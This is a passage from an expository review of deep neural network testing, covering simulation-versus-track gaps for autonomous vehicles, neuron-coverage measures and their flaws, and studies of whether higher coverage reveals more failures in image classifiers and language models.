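*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports track tests of a full-size car. Two scenarios that had failed in simulation were run eight times in total, and the car violated the safety requirement in five of those runs. In one of the five, the car braked, inched forward repeatedly while the test pedestrian hesitated, and finally hit the pedestrian. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes all five violations (62.5% of the runs) as real collisions, but only that one was. The survey adds that 93.3% of the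 scenarios that were safe in simulation were also safe in reality.

Eight runs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be between about 25% and 90%. The track results also varied from run to run, and in one scenario the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres. Another scenario was safe in simulation with 5.85 metres to spare, but on the track the real car came within 1.94 metres.

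A model car allows many more tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulated copy of it on the same track. They tested three network designs with 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each, for a total of 285 tests in each environment. The physical and simulated outcomes matched in 165 tests (58%).

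The study sorts outcomes into three grades, depending on whether the car completes the lap, leaves the track briefly, or leaves it for good. If a match means the same grade, chance alone would produce one about 45% of the time, given how common each grade was, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The simulator also produced too few severe failures. The simulated car left the track for good in 152 cases, compared with 191 for the physical car.

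Adversarial changes, which an attacker calculates to mislead the network, instead caused more failures in simulation. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 tests and the physical one in 22. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts such precisely calculated changes. Part of the mismatch may come from the networks rather than the simulator, because they trained a separate network for each environment.

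The same test can also give different results in different simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison in which pedestrian-detection tests gave inconsistent results in two commercial simulators. To address this, Biagiola and colleagues ran each test road in two simulators and reported a failure only when it occurred in both. This predicted failures better than either simulator alone.

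However, the failures it predicted occurred in a third simulator, a detailed digital copy of the same kind of model car, not in a physical vehicle. Another drawback of requiring agreement is that the report omits any failure that only one simulator can reproduce, perhaps because only that one models the relevant physics.

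## What coverage measures count and what they leave out

A tester who has valid inputs and a way to judge the answers still has to decide when to stop testing. Programmers use statement coverage to help them decide, and Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as its counterpart for networks. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other measures. They count different things, so the same tests can score 100% on one and zero on another.

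### Neuron coverage and its threshold

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : there is an x ∈ T with a(n, x) > t}| / |N|.

Here N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests, a(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on test x, and t is the threshold. The vertical bars mean "the number of". A neuron counts once, whether one test activates it or all of them do.

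*DeepXplore* describes a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it, but its printed formula has "for all x" instead of "there is an x". Read literally, the formula would count only neurons that every test activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) write the formula with "there is an x" in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

The score depends heavily on the threshold. DeepXplore's main runs used 0, so any positive activation counted, while the comparison with code coverage used 0.75. At 0.75, ten photographs activated 1.5% of the neurons in VGG-16 and 0.3% of those in ResNet50. Activation sizes can differ between layers, so for some networks Pei and colleagues first rescaled each layer, setting its lowest activation to 0 and its highest to 1. The most active neuron in a layer then always counts, however small its original activation.

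The network's design also affects the score. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compare two common functions that neurons apply to their sums. The sigmoid function always gives a number above 0, so with a threshold of 0 a single input covers nearly the whole network. The tanh function gives numbers between −1 and 1, so coverage is much lower. Yet an engineer can convert a sigmoid network into a tanh network that gives exactly the same answers, because

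sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2),

and the weights and constants can absorb the difference. Neuron coverage can therefore differ greatly between two networks that behave identically on every input.

### A perfect score with a failure left over

Take a tiny version of the network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron is active for noses and the other for the colour red. The network calculates

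s = red − nose + 0.5

and answers "car" if s is positive and "face" otherwise.

| Picture | Nose neuron | Red neuron | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Face |
| Red car | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Car |
| Grey car | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Car |
| Face with a red nose | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Car (wrong) |

A tester who runs only the first two pictures, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), activates both neurons. Neuron coverage is 100% and both answers are right, but the tests miss the failure at (1, 1). The measure records whether each neuron has been active, not which neurons have been active together.

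Real networks have many more neurons, but full coverage can still be easy to reach. Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage and how many seed inputs it needed.

| Networks | Seeds | Time to 100% neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 7 to 8 seconds |
| Steering | 12 | 10 to 12 seconds |
| Photographs | 35 | 43 to 45 seconds |
| PDF malware | 6 | 23 to 31 seconds |
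| Android malware | 16 | 153 to 196 seconds |

For the image networks, these figures leave out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives output from every neuron in the previous layer. Pei and colleagues excluded these layers because some of their neurons are very hard to activate, so 100% coverage here means that every neuron outside those layers was activated.

A measure that reaches its maximum this early is a poor stopping rule. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have used 35 photographs and seen few of the nearly 2,000 disagreements that DeepXplore found for each photograph classifier.

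Full coverage also doesn't require varied tests. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) trained a digit classifier with two neurons in one of its last layers and found that images of the digit 1 alone covered both neurons.

### Finer counts for single neurons

One response is to record how strongly each neuron was active. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They divide this range into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

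KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's output range into k sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. It saturates more slowly than basic neuron coverage because each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so full coverage takes at least k tests. However, it requires a lot of record-keeping. Byun and colleagues calculate that a network with 100 million neurons and 100 sections per neuron has ten billion sections to track, and that the record for a single test takes 1.25 gigabytes. In their experiments, they used at most 20 sections and measured only the last few layers of the larger networks.

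The finer count still treats each neuron separately. In the example, if one neuron's activation falls as the other's rises, ten tests can reach all ten sections of both neurons without both activations ever being high at once.

Ma and colleagues call activations outside the training range the corner-case region. Neuron boundary coverage counts the neurons that tests push into this region, and a variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only those pushed above the top of their range. These measures reward unusual inputs, which neuron coverage does not do directly. But an input can push a neuron outside its range without being rare in any interesting way. If the 70,000 MNIST images were split at random into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, the image that activates a given neuron most would have a one in seven chance of landing in the test set. Ignoring any effect of training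 on particular images, an ordinary test set would therefore push about 14% of the neurons above their training range.

Some of the region below the range is also unreachable. If a neuron replaces negative sums with zero and output zero on at least one training image, its output can't fall below the range. Meaningless images, which can raise neuron coverage, may also push neurons out of their range more easily than valid images do.

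Top-k neuron coverage counts a neuron if its activation is among the k highest in its layer on at least one test. It needs no activation threshold, but the tester has to choose k. Since it compares neurons within a layer, differences in scale between layers don't matter. A neuron whose activations are always modest may never count, even if the network relies on it. In the example, with k = 1, the nose neuron is the most active on the ordinary face and the red neuron is the most active on the red car, so those two tests again score 100%.

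### Measures of neurons acting together

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard than statement coverage. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example of a decision that is true if either a > 3 or b = 0, and c is not 4. Four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC, although the three conditions have eight combinations.

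| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and the decision changes. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for the second condition, and of tests 1 and 4 for the third.

Sun and colleagues adapt this to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main measure, sign-sign coverage, counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if, from one test to the other, the neuron in the earlier layer switches between active and inactive, every other neuron in that layer keeps its state, and the neuron in the later layer switches too. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be active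 in one of the two tests.

This measure does expose the red-nosed face. We can treat s as the sum of a neuron in the next layer and pair that neuron with the red neuron. If the nose neuron is inactive, s is at least 0.5, so switching the red neuron on or off never changes the answer. To cover the pair, the nose neuron therefore has to be active in both tests. In one of those tests the red neuron must also be active, and the network then answers "car", which is the failure.

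A failure that needs three features at once could still go undetected, because sign-sign coverage requires testing each pair of neurons under only one setting of the others. Covering every setting would require a test for every activation pattern, and there are usually far too many. Sign-sign coverage is also harder to achieve than the single-neuron measures. On ten digit-recognition networks with 152 to 378 neurons, Sun and colleagues reached between 86.7% and 100% coverage, and the three lowest scores came from networks with five hidden layers (those between input and output).

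A neuron can switch even when no neuron in the previous layer does, if the activations in that layer change enough. Sun and colleagues therefore define three further measures that count large changes in activation as well as switches. The tester has to decide how large a change must be to count. Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 in one measure and 5 in another, and admit that these choices are experimental.

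Other measures follow neurons through more than two layers. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, which counts sequences of active and inactive neurons across connected layers. One network that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 2,860 pairs of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers but 92,862 paths through all three. Each path can have several combinations of active and inactive neurons.

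Neuron path coverage reduces this number by keeping only the neurons that contributed most to the network's decisions, according to a method that traces each output back through the layers. These paths are closer to a rule that the network follows. But the result depends on the tracing method, which needs access to the weights. The measure also sorts training data by class, so it does not apply directly to a network that outputs a steering angle.

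### Distance from the training data

None of these measures gives much information about a single test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead score how unusual each input is for the network, by comparing its activations with those from the training data. One version estimates how densely the training activations fill the area around the new ones, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The other version uses distances:

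surprise(x) = d₁ / d₂.

The network assigns x to a class. d₁ is the distance from the activations of x to those of the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class, and d₂ is the distance from that example's activations to those of the nearest training example that the network puts in any other class.

Suppose the example network's training data contain only the first three pictures in its table. The network classifies the red-nosed face as a car, and the nearest training car is the red one at (0, 1), so d₁ is 1. The distance from the red car to the nearest face, at (1, 0), is about 1.41, so the surprise is 0.71. A slightly duller red car, at (0, 0.9), scores only 0.07.

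To turn these scores into a coverage measure, the tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets and calculates the share that contain at least one test. The limit is needed because inputs can be arbitrarily surprising, and very surprising ones may be irrelevant, such as a picture of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier. Dividing scores into buckets also loses information. An intensely red car with activations (0, 2) scores 0.71 as well, so it fills the same bucket, and the tests can reach full coverage without the red-nosed face.

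Both versions have to compare each new input with the stored activations of the training data, which is slow for large networks. The distance version also needs classes, so it doesn't suit continuous outputs such as steering angles. The results depend on which layer the tester chooses.

### Covering the input space instead

Guo and colleagues found that about 87% of the coverage measures in their survey use information from inside the network. Most of the rest divide up the inputs or outputs. Manifold combination coverage, the measure that Byun and colleagues propose, uses a variational autoencoder to compress each input into d numbers. It divides each number's range into k sections that contain equal shares of the training data. The score is

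MCC(T) = (combinations of sections that contain a test) / kᵈ.

In one illustration with d = 2 and k = 10, a set of 45 handwritten digits filled 34 of the 100 combinations. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out all 2s and 6s, and some of the empty combinations corresponded to those digits. The autoencoder can also generate an image from an empty combination to show a tester what is missing. One of the images generated this way was a 0 in a style that the tests lacked.

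The number of combinations grows quickly with d. The experiments used seven numbers with five or six sections each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 combinations, so 10,000 tests could fill at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them. Many combinations may not correspond to any valid input. A later measure, Input Distribution Coverage, tries to reduce this problem by filtering out inputs unlike the training data. The seven numbers may also not separate the features that matter. If one represented noses and another redness, full coverage would require a red-nosed face. But if the autoencoder had learned to ignore small patches of colour, a red-nosed face could fall into the same combination as an ordinary one.

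The table below lists how many targets each measure has in the network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, and what each would require in the two-neuron example.

| Measure | Number of targets | Does full coverage require the red-nosed face? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 152 | No |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 15,200 | No |
| Boundary coverage, upper end only | 152 | No |
| Top-k coverage | 152 | No |
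| Sign-sign coverage | 2,860 between hidden layers | Yes |
| Surprise coverage, 1,000 buckets | 1,000 | No |
| Manifold combinations, k = 5, d = 7 | 78,125 | Only if the features separate noses from redness |
| Every activation pattern | Up to 2¹⁵², about 6 × 10⁴⁵ | Yes |

### Neural Coverage and the case against it

Most of these measures require the tester to choose a threshold, a number of sections or a limit, and the score can change a great deal with the choice. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a better measure, which include using activations as continuous numbers, accounting for how the neurons in a layer vary together, being quick to update and leaving the tester no settings to choose. In 2023 they presented Neural Coverage, which meets all eight.

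Neural Coverage is based on covariance. The covariance of two neurons is the average, over all tests, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activation spreads. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

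(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower this score. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Adding tests cannot lower statement coverage, because the lines that earlier tests ran still count as covered.

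The same thing happens with the red-nosed face. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a Neural Coverage of 0.25. Adding (1, 1), the only test that exposes the failure, lowers it to 0.17.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the score could fall, so their method ignores any input that doesn't raise it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two add nothing and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. To measure the effect in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two sets of photographs. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences this large could reverse a comparison between two similar test sets.

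The Neural Coverage score also has no maximum, so a tester who reaches 3.1 can't tell whether the tests are nearly complete or barely started, or when to stop. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the decision not to use thresholds and sections, since a percentage requires a fixed list of targets.

The way the formula adds up its terms causes two further problems. More than 89% of the total came from the last layer in every network tested, so the other layers have little effect on the score. And a layer in which the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third can get the same score as one in which only the first and third vary together. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. This works better in the two-neuron example, where the determinant rises from 0 to 0.04 when the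 red-nosed face is added. But for a single neuron the determinant is just the variance, so it would still fall from 100 to 62.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the change doesn't solve the main problems.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared Neural Coverage with other coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed, for example, that 10,000 ordinary test images should score higher than a set of slightly altered images that the network still classified correctly. When Kim and colleagues tested both sets on 101 deliberately flawed networks, the altered images exposed 46 of them and the ordinary images exposed 44. That difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also helped create surprise coverage, a competing measure, but readers can check their calculations.

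The case for Neural Coverage is stronger when it guides a search. A fuzzer only has to check whether a new input differs enough from earlier ones to be worth altering further. It helps that the score has no maximum, because the search is less likely to get stuck, as the DeepHunter run described earlier did once neuron coverage stopped rising. Speed also matters, and Yuan and colleagues found that searches guided by older measures spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. They report that searches guided by Neural Coverage found more errors, and more varied ones, than searches guided by its rivals. Kim and colleagues agree that this part of the study was properly designed and that the measure is useful for generating tests. However, it gives higher scores to inputs that spread the activations further apart, so a fuzzer using it could discard a new combination of familiar features,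 as it would the red-nosed face.

### Why a neuron is not like a statement

Each statement in a program was written to do a particular job, so an unexecuted statement is a definite gap in testing. A neuron may have no particular job of its own. This is a problem for all measures of a network's interior, and better formulas can't fix it. Pei and colleagues justified treating neurons like statements by citing research in which each neuron tended to detect its own feature, independently of the others. Yuan and colleagues reject this assumption because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are heavily entangled. For example, a network may represent noses by a pattern across fifty neurons, each of which also helps recognise other things. Activating all fifty, one at a time, would not test how the network handles noses.

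An inactive neuron also differs from a line of code that has not run, because it can still affect the output. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an activation of 0.7 counts as inactive but still influences the next layer. Even an output of zero can decide the answer, as in the example network, which recognises a grey car only because its nose neuron outputs zero.

A programmer can usually tell which test an unexecuted line needs, but Byun and colleagues point out that it's unclear what an uncovered neuron means or what a tester should do about it. DeepXplore can use the gradient to search for an input that activates the neuron, but the tester still doesn't know which rule, if any, that input has tested.

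Guo and colleagues describe several newer measures that count only neurons that strongly influence the output, and one that counts cause-and-effect links between neurons. These measures may reflect the network's actual rules more closely, but only to the extent that the method for finding the important neurons or links is correct.

Retraining a network also means that the tester has to measure coverage again from the start, because it can change every parameter, and the neuron that responded to noses may respond to something else afterwards. Editing one function in a program, by contrast, leaves the meaning of most other lines unchanged. A measure over the input space avoids the problem with retraining, since its targets stay the same until someone changes the autoencoder.

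## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A coverage score could help a tester in three ways. It may rise with the number of distinct failures a test set exposes, so the tester could use it to choose between two sets. Raising the score may lead a generator to failures it would otherwise miss. The score may also show when few failures remain and testing can stop. Most experiments have tested the first two uses, and basic neuron coverage has done badly at both.

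### Comparing two test sets

Researchers first supported their coverage measures with an experiment that doubled the size of the test set. They measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, added an equal number of images altered to fool the network, and measured again. Coverage rose, and they concluded that it responds to failures, but it could have risen because the set was larger.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports coverage for ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs. A set of 5,000 ordinary images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 altered images raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5%.

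They then fixed the size of the test sets at 1,000 inputs. They used nine networks, which classified digits or photographs, steered cars or recognised spoken words, and altered each network's inputs in up to four ways, making 29 combinations of network and alteration. For each combination they built 500 test sets, mixing ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of altered inputs. This is 1 if a larger share always goes with higher coverage, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if it always goes with lower coverage. They counted 0.4 as the start of a moderate correlation.

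| Measure | Combinations at 0.4 or above | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| Top-k coverage | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
| k-multisection coverage | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 13 of 29 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 5 of 25 | −0.74 | 0.78 |

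Neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation. Its lowest correlation, −0.86, was for a steering network tested with brightened or darkened photographs, the same kind of change that produced nearly all of DeepXplore's image results. Test sets with more of these altered photographs tended to activate fewer neurons.

Sign-sign coverage, a stricter measure that would have required a tester to try the red-nosed face, didn't help either. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 for it in a smaller experiment with one photograph classifier.

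The density version of surprise coverage did best, but mainly on simple data. Its correlation was about 0.91 for digits and between 0.71 and 0.99 for steering, but only between −0.04 and 0.19 for ImageNet's large photographs. The results also depended on the upper limit that the tester sets for surprise. The main experiment used the highest value found in any test input. Lowering the limit to cut off the top tenth of values changed one correlation for ResNet-20 from 0.71 to −0.86. The advantage probably disappeared because only strongly altered images had been filling the topmost buckets, which the lower limit removed.

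The conclusions were the same when Chen and colleagues used the share of failing inputs instead of the share of altered ones. With ordinary inputs alone, no measure reached 0.4 on any network. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because ordinary test sets of equal size contain similar numbers of failures, which leaves little variation for any measure to detect. For example, the study's digit reader misreads only about 13 of a random thousand digits.

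None of these correlations is based on distinct failures. Chen and colleagues counted every wrong answer separately, without checking whether several had the same cause, and they say that all earlier studies did the same because sorting failures takes so much manual work. A measure could be good at revealing new failure modes and still do badly in this experiment if those modes added few wrong answers, but there is no evidence yet that any measure does this.

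Coverage has a similar problem in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs that found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the ability to find faults, after controlling for the number of tests.

### How large changes produce a misleading correlation

Even a strong correlation would not show that coverage finds failures. A large change to an image tends to push neurons to unusual activations, and it also tends to cause a wrong answer. Here are four test sets with invented numbers:

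| Test set | Changes to the images | Coverage | Failures in 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 50% | 11 |
| B | Small | 54% | 10 |
| C | Large | 66% | 40 |
| D | Large | 70% | 39 |

Across all four sets, higher coverage goes with many more failures. But between A and B, or between C and D, the set with higher coverage has slightly fewer failures. The size of the changes explains the whole relationship, so a tester who wanted more failures could make larger changes without measuring any neurons.

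Chen and colleagues found something like this in their experiments. On ResNet-20, strong neuron activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with the share of images altered by one method, which takes a single step of fixed size in the direction that increases the network's error. For three other methods, which try to keep the change small, the correlation was at most 0.14. Their explanation is that the first method produces images further from the originals, including some that no longer belong to the task.

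Invalid images make this worse, since they can both raise coverage and count as failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran DeepXplore and DeepTest on road photographs in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Many of the resulting images were completely white but still labeled with the original steering angle as the correct answer.

A preliminary study also gives reason to expect failures at every level of coverage. Coverage measures divide a network's possible activations into small cells. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that images altered to fool the network were spread throughout these cells, while natural images were very sparse. If failing inputs are nearly everywhere, a search designed to cause errors will find them in almost any cell it reaches, and it will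 also fill new cells. Li and colleagues therefore credit the failures reported in earlier work to the search for errors rather than to high coverage.

### Separating errors from typos in language models

Testing whether coverage responds to errors requires comparing altered inputs that the network gets wrong with similarly altered inputs that it still gets right. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Antidote or Placebo?* for language models based on the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots.

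They used six models. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoders, which turn text into numbers that another layer can classify. GPT-2 and Llama 2 are decoders, which generate text one piece at a time, and T5 combines the two designs. The tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, recognising questions that mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

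For the classification tasks, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They made 5,000 noisy versions by changing letters or words slightly without changing the model's answer. They also made 5,000 failing versions, using three published attack methods that alter letters, words or both until the answer changes. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer.

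They then compared how much coverage rose when they added the noisy texts and when they added the failing ones. Each cell below gives the two increases in percentage points, with noisy texts first.

| Measure | Decoders | Encoders | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9; 4.1 | 2.4; 2.6 | 2.8; 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.9 | 4.2; 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6; 22.1 | 19.3; 19.8 | 20.8; 19.9 |
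| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8; 22.6 | 19.4; 20.1 | 20.6; 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1; 0.6 | 0.7; 1.0 | 0.5; 0.6 |

Boundary coverage rose by about 20 points whichever texts were added. Averaged over all measures and settings, the failing texts added only 0.32 points more than the noisy ones. The study also reports this difference as 0.28, and the averages in its table give 0.23, but all three figures are tiny. Nearly all of the increase came from adding altered texts of any kind.

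The small difference is not just chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage still had room to rise. Two gaps were larger than the average, both in the decoders. Failing texts raised neuron coverage at the 0.75 threshold about twice as much as noisy ones did, and causality-aware coverage, which counts cause-and-effect links between neurons, about six times as much. These are the only real hints in the table that a measure might respond to errors themselves, and neither gap was as large in the other models.

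Neural Coverage, the measure based on covariance, fell every time the researchers added texts, whether noisy or failing. Kim and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in a different kind of network.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which may have made errors harder to detect. In a long review, a neuron's strong reaction to one misspelled word barely changes the average. They chose the average to reduce noise and limit the computation, and they suggest that later work select particular words or layers. The models are also old and small by current standards. The largest was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, although the results were similar from BERT's 110 million parameters upwards.

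### Guiding a generator

A coverage measure that can't rank finished test sets might still help to generate them. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering. They took two standard methods for altering images to cause errors and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer, which pushes inactive neurons above the threshold. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each by varying the weight of this term and other settings.

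The attacks failed more often as the weight on the coverage term rose. The average share of images that fooled the network was 65% without the term, 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. Much of this fall is unsurprising, because a search that pursues two goals usually does worse on each. DeepXplore's own coverage term likewise reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. A tester would accept finding fewer failures if the remaining ones were better.

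So Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how natural the images looked, using two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They correlated each quality with neuron coverage in 64 ways, across different networks, attacks and thresholds.

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
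| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance across classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong correlations with errors came from the same digit network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67, so a tester would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same images depending on an arbitrary setting.

The loss of balance occurs because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search can raise coverage by making every input look like one of those classes. One experiment started with 30 images of each digit, all classified correctly, and raised neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8s, up from 10%. The 8 is the digit that activates the most neurons on average.

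Their added term is only one way of raising coverage, and another might do less harm. But they also examined DeepXplore's own test sets for digit recognition and driving, and found no strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and any of the three qualities.

A more direct comparison is between a search that tries to raise coverage and one that ignores it. Shenao Yan and colleagues made this comparison in 2020, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated it. A gradient-based method, which changes each input in the direction that most increases the network's error, found more failures than coverage-driven methods. Inputs that raised coverage were also no better for retraining. DeepXplore uses gradients both to make networks disagree and to activate neurons, so this result is evidence against its coverage term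 but not against its gradient search.

Coverage works better in fuzzing, where it is used only to choose which altered inputs to keep and alter again. The choice of measure can greatly affect how many failures fuzzing finds. In the DeepHunter run, neuron coverage led to none, while five other measures led to thousands.

Ren and colleagues tried the same approach on language models. They generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 seed texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of the method kept a text for further changes if it raised coverage and the model still answered correctly. The table gives the results for classification.

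| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 new texts | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | None |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined measures found 456 more failures than unguided changes did, an increase of 29%, or 4.56 percentage points. The study's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but nothing in its results matches that figure. Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which could easily be chance.

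Even the gain from combining three measures may not come from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided search altered only the original texts, while the guided one could alter the same text several times. More changes to a text tend to cause more errors, whether or not they raise coverage. Combining three measures also keeps the most texts for further changes, so it would find the most failures even if coverage were uninformative. A fairer comparison would let the unguided search keep the same number of texts, chosen at random, for further changes.

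The gain also has to justify the extra time guidance takes. At its observed rate, an unguided search would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 failures. If it could generate and check the additional 2,900 texts in less than 265 seconds, which is about eleven per second, guidance would save no time.

For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured how much the changes lowered BLEU, which scores the overlap between a model's output and a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.1% without guidance and by 10.7% with guidance from all three measures. Using all three added more than two hours of computing. The same doubt about repeated changes applies to these results.

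### Deciding when to stop

Coverage can serve as a stopping rule only if it is related to the failures that remain. In the experiments on BERT, the 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly already reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, and 99.9% at 0.5. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have found no failures, yet the attack methods produced 5,000 failing texts from the same material.

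A stricter threshold avoids the false reassurance but doesn't show when to stop testing. At 0.75, the correctly classified texts covered 83% of BERT's neurons and 37% of Llama 2's. These numbers don't show whether any text could activate the remaining neurons, or whether Llama 2 is further from being fully tested than BERT.

Researchers could study this use by taking networks with planted faults, such as the 101 deliberately flawed networks that Kim and colleagues used, and measuring how many flaws remain undetected as coverage rises. Without that measurement, stopping at 80% or 95% coverage is arbitrary.

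### Coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of coverage can reply to these studies that a coverage score describes the variety of a test set, and that testers should combine it with other measures instead of expecting it to detect errors. Pei and colleagues included their coverage term to make the generated inputs more varied, and Yuan and colleagues judged Neural Coverage partly by how well it reflects variety.

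Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They compared 5,000 different texts with 5,000 made by slightly altering at most 500 originals, and with a larger set made from the same originals. A good measure should rank the different texts first, the larger altered set second and the smaller altered set last. The measures produced this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Boundary coverage of Llama 2 in classification, for example, was 45%, 36% and 26%. Most of the exceptions involved Neural Coverage or thresholds so low that coverage was close to 100% for every set.

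Coverage also changed with the mix of categories. The researchers compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. The sets ranked in the expected order in 30 of 33 combinations. For Llama 2, strong neuron activation coverage was 29% with 2,500 texts from one category, 33% with 5,000 from that category, and 45% with 5,000 from two categories.

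These comparisons are easy. Without measuring any activations, a tester would notice that thousands of texts are near-copies of a few hundred, and could count the categories if the texts had labels. Coverage would be more useful for unlabelled data, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose a balanced sample for people to label. This is sensible because a varied sample is more likely than a repetitive one to include a rare condition, although it may still miss the condition that matters.

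Harel-Canada and colleagues also do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective of a search. Coverage may reflect variety in texts or images that someone has collected. But their result with the 8s shows that a generator built to maximise coverage can make the test set less varied, so variety is a weak argument for using coverage as the objective.

### What the 2019 commentary expected

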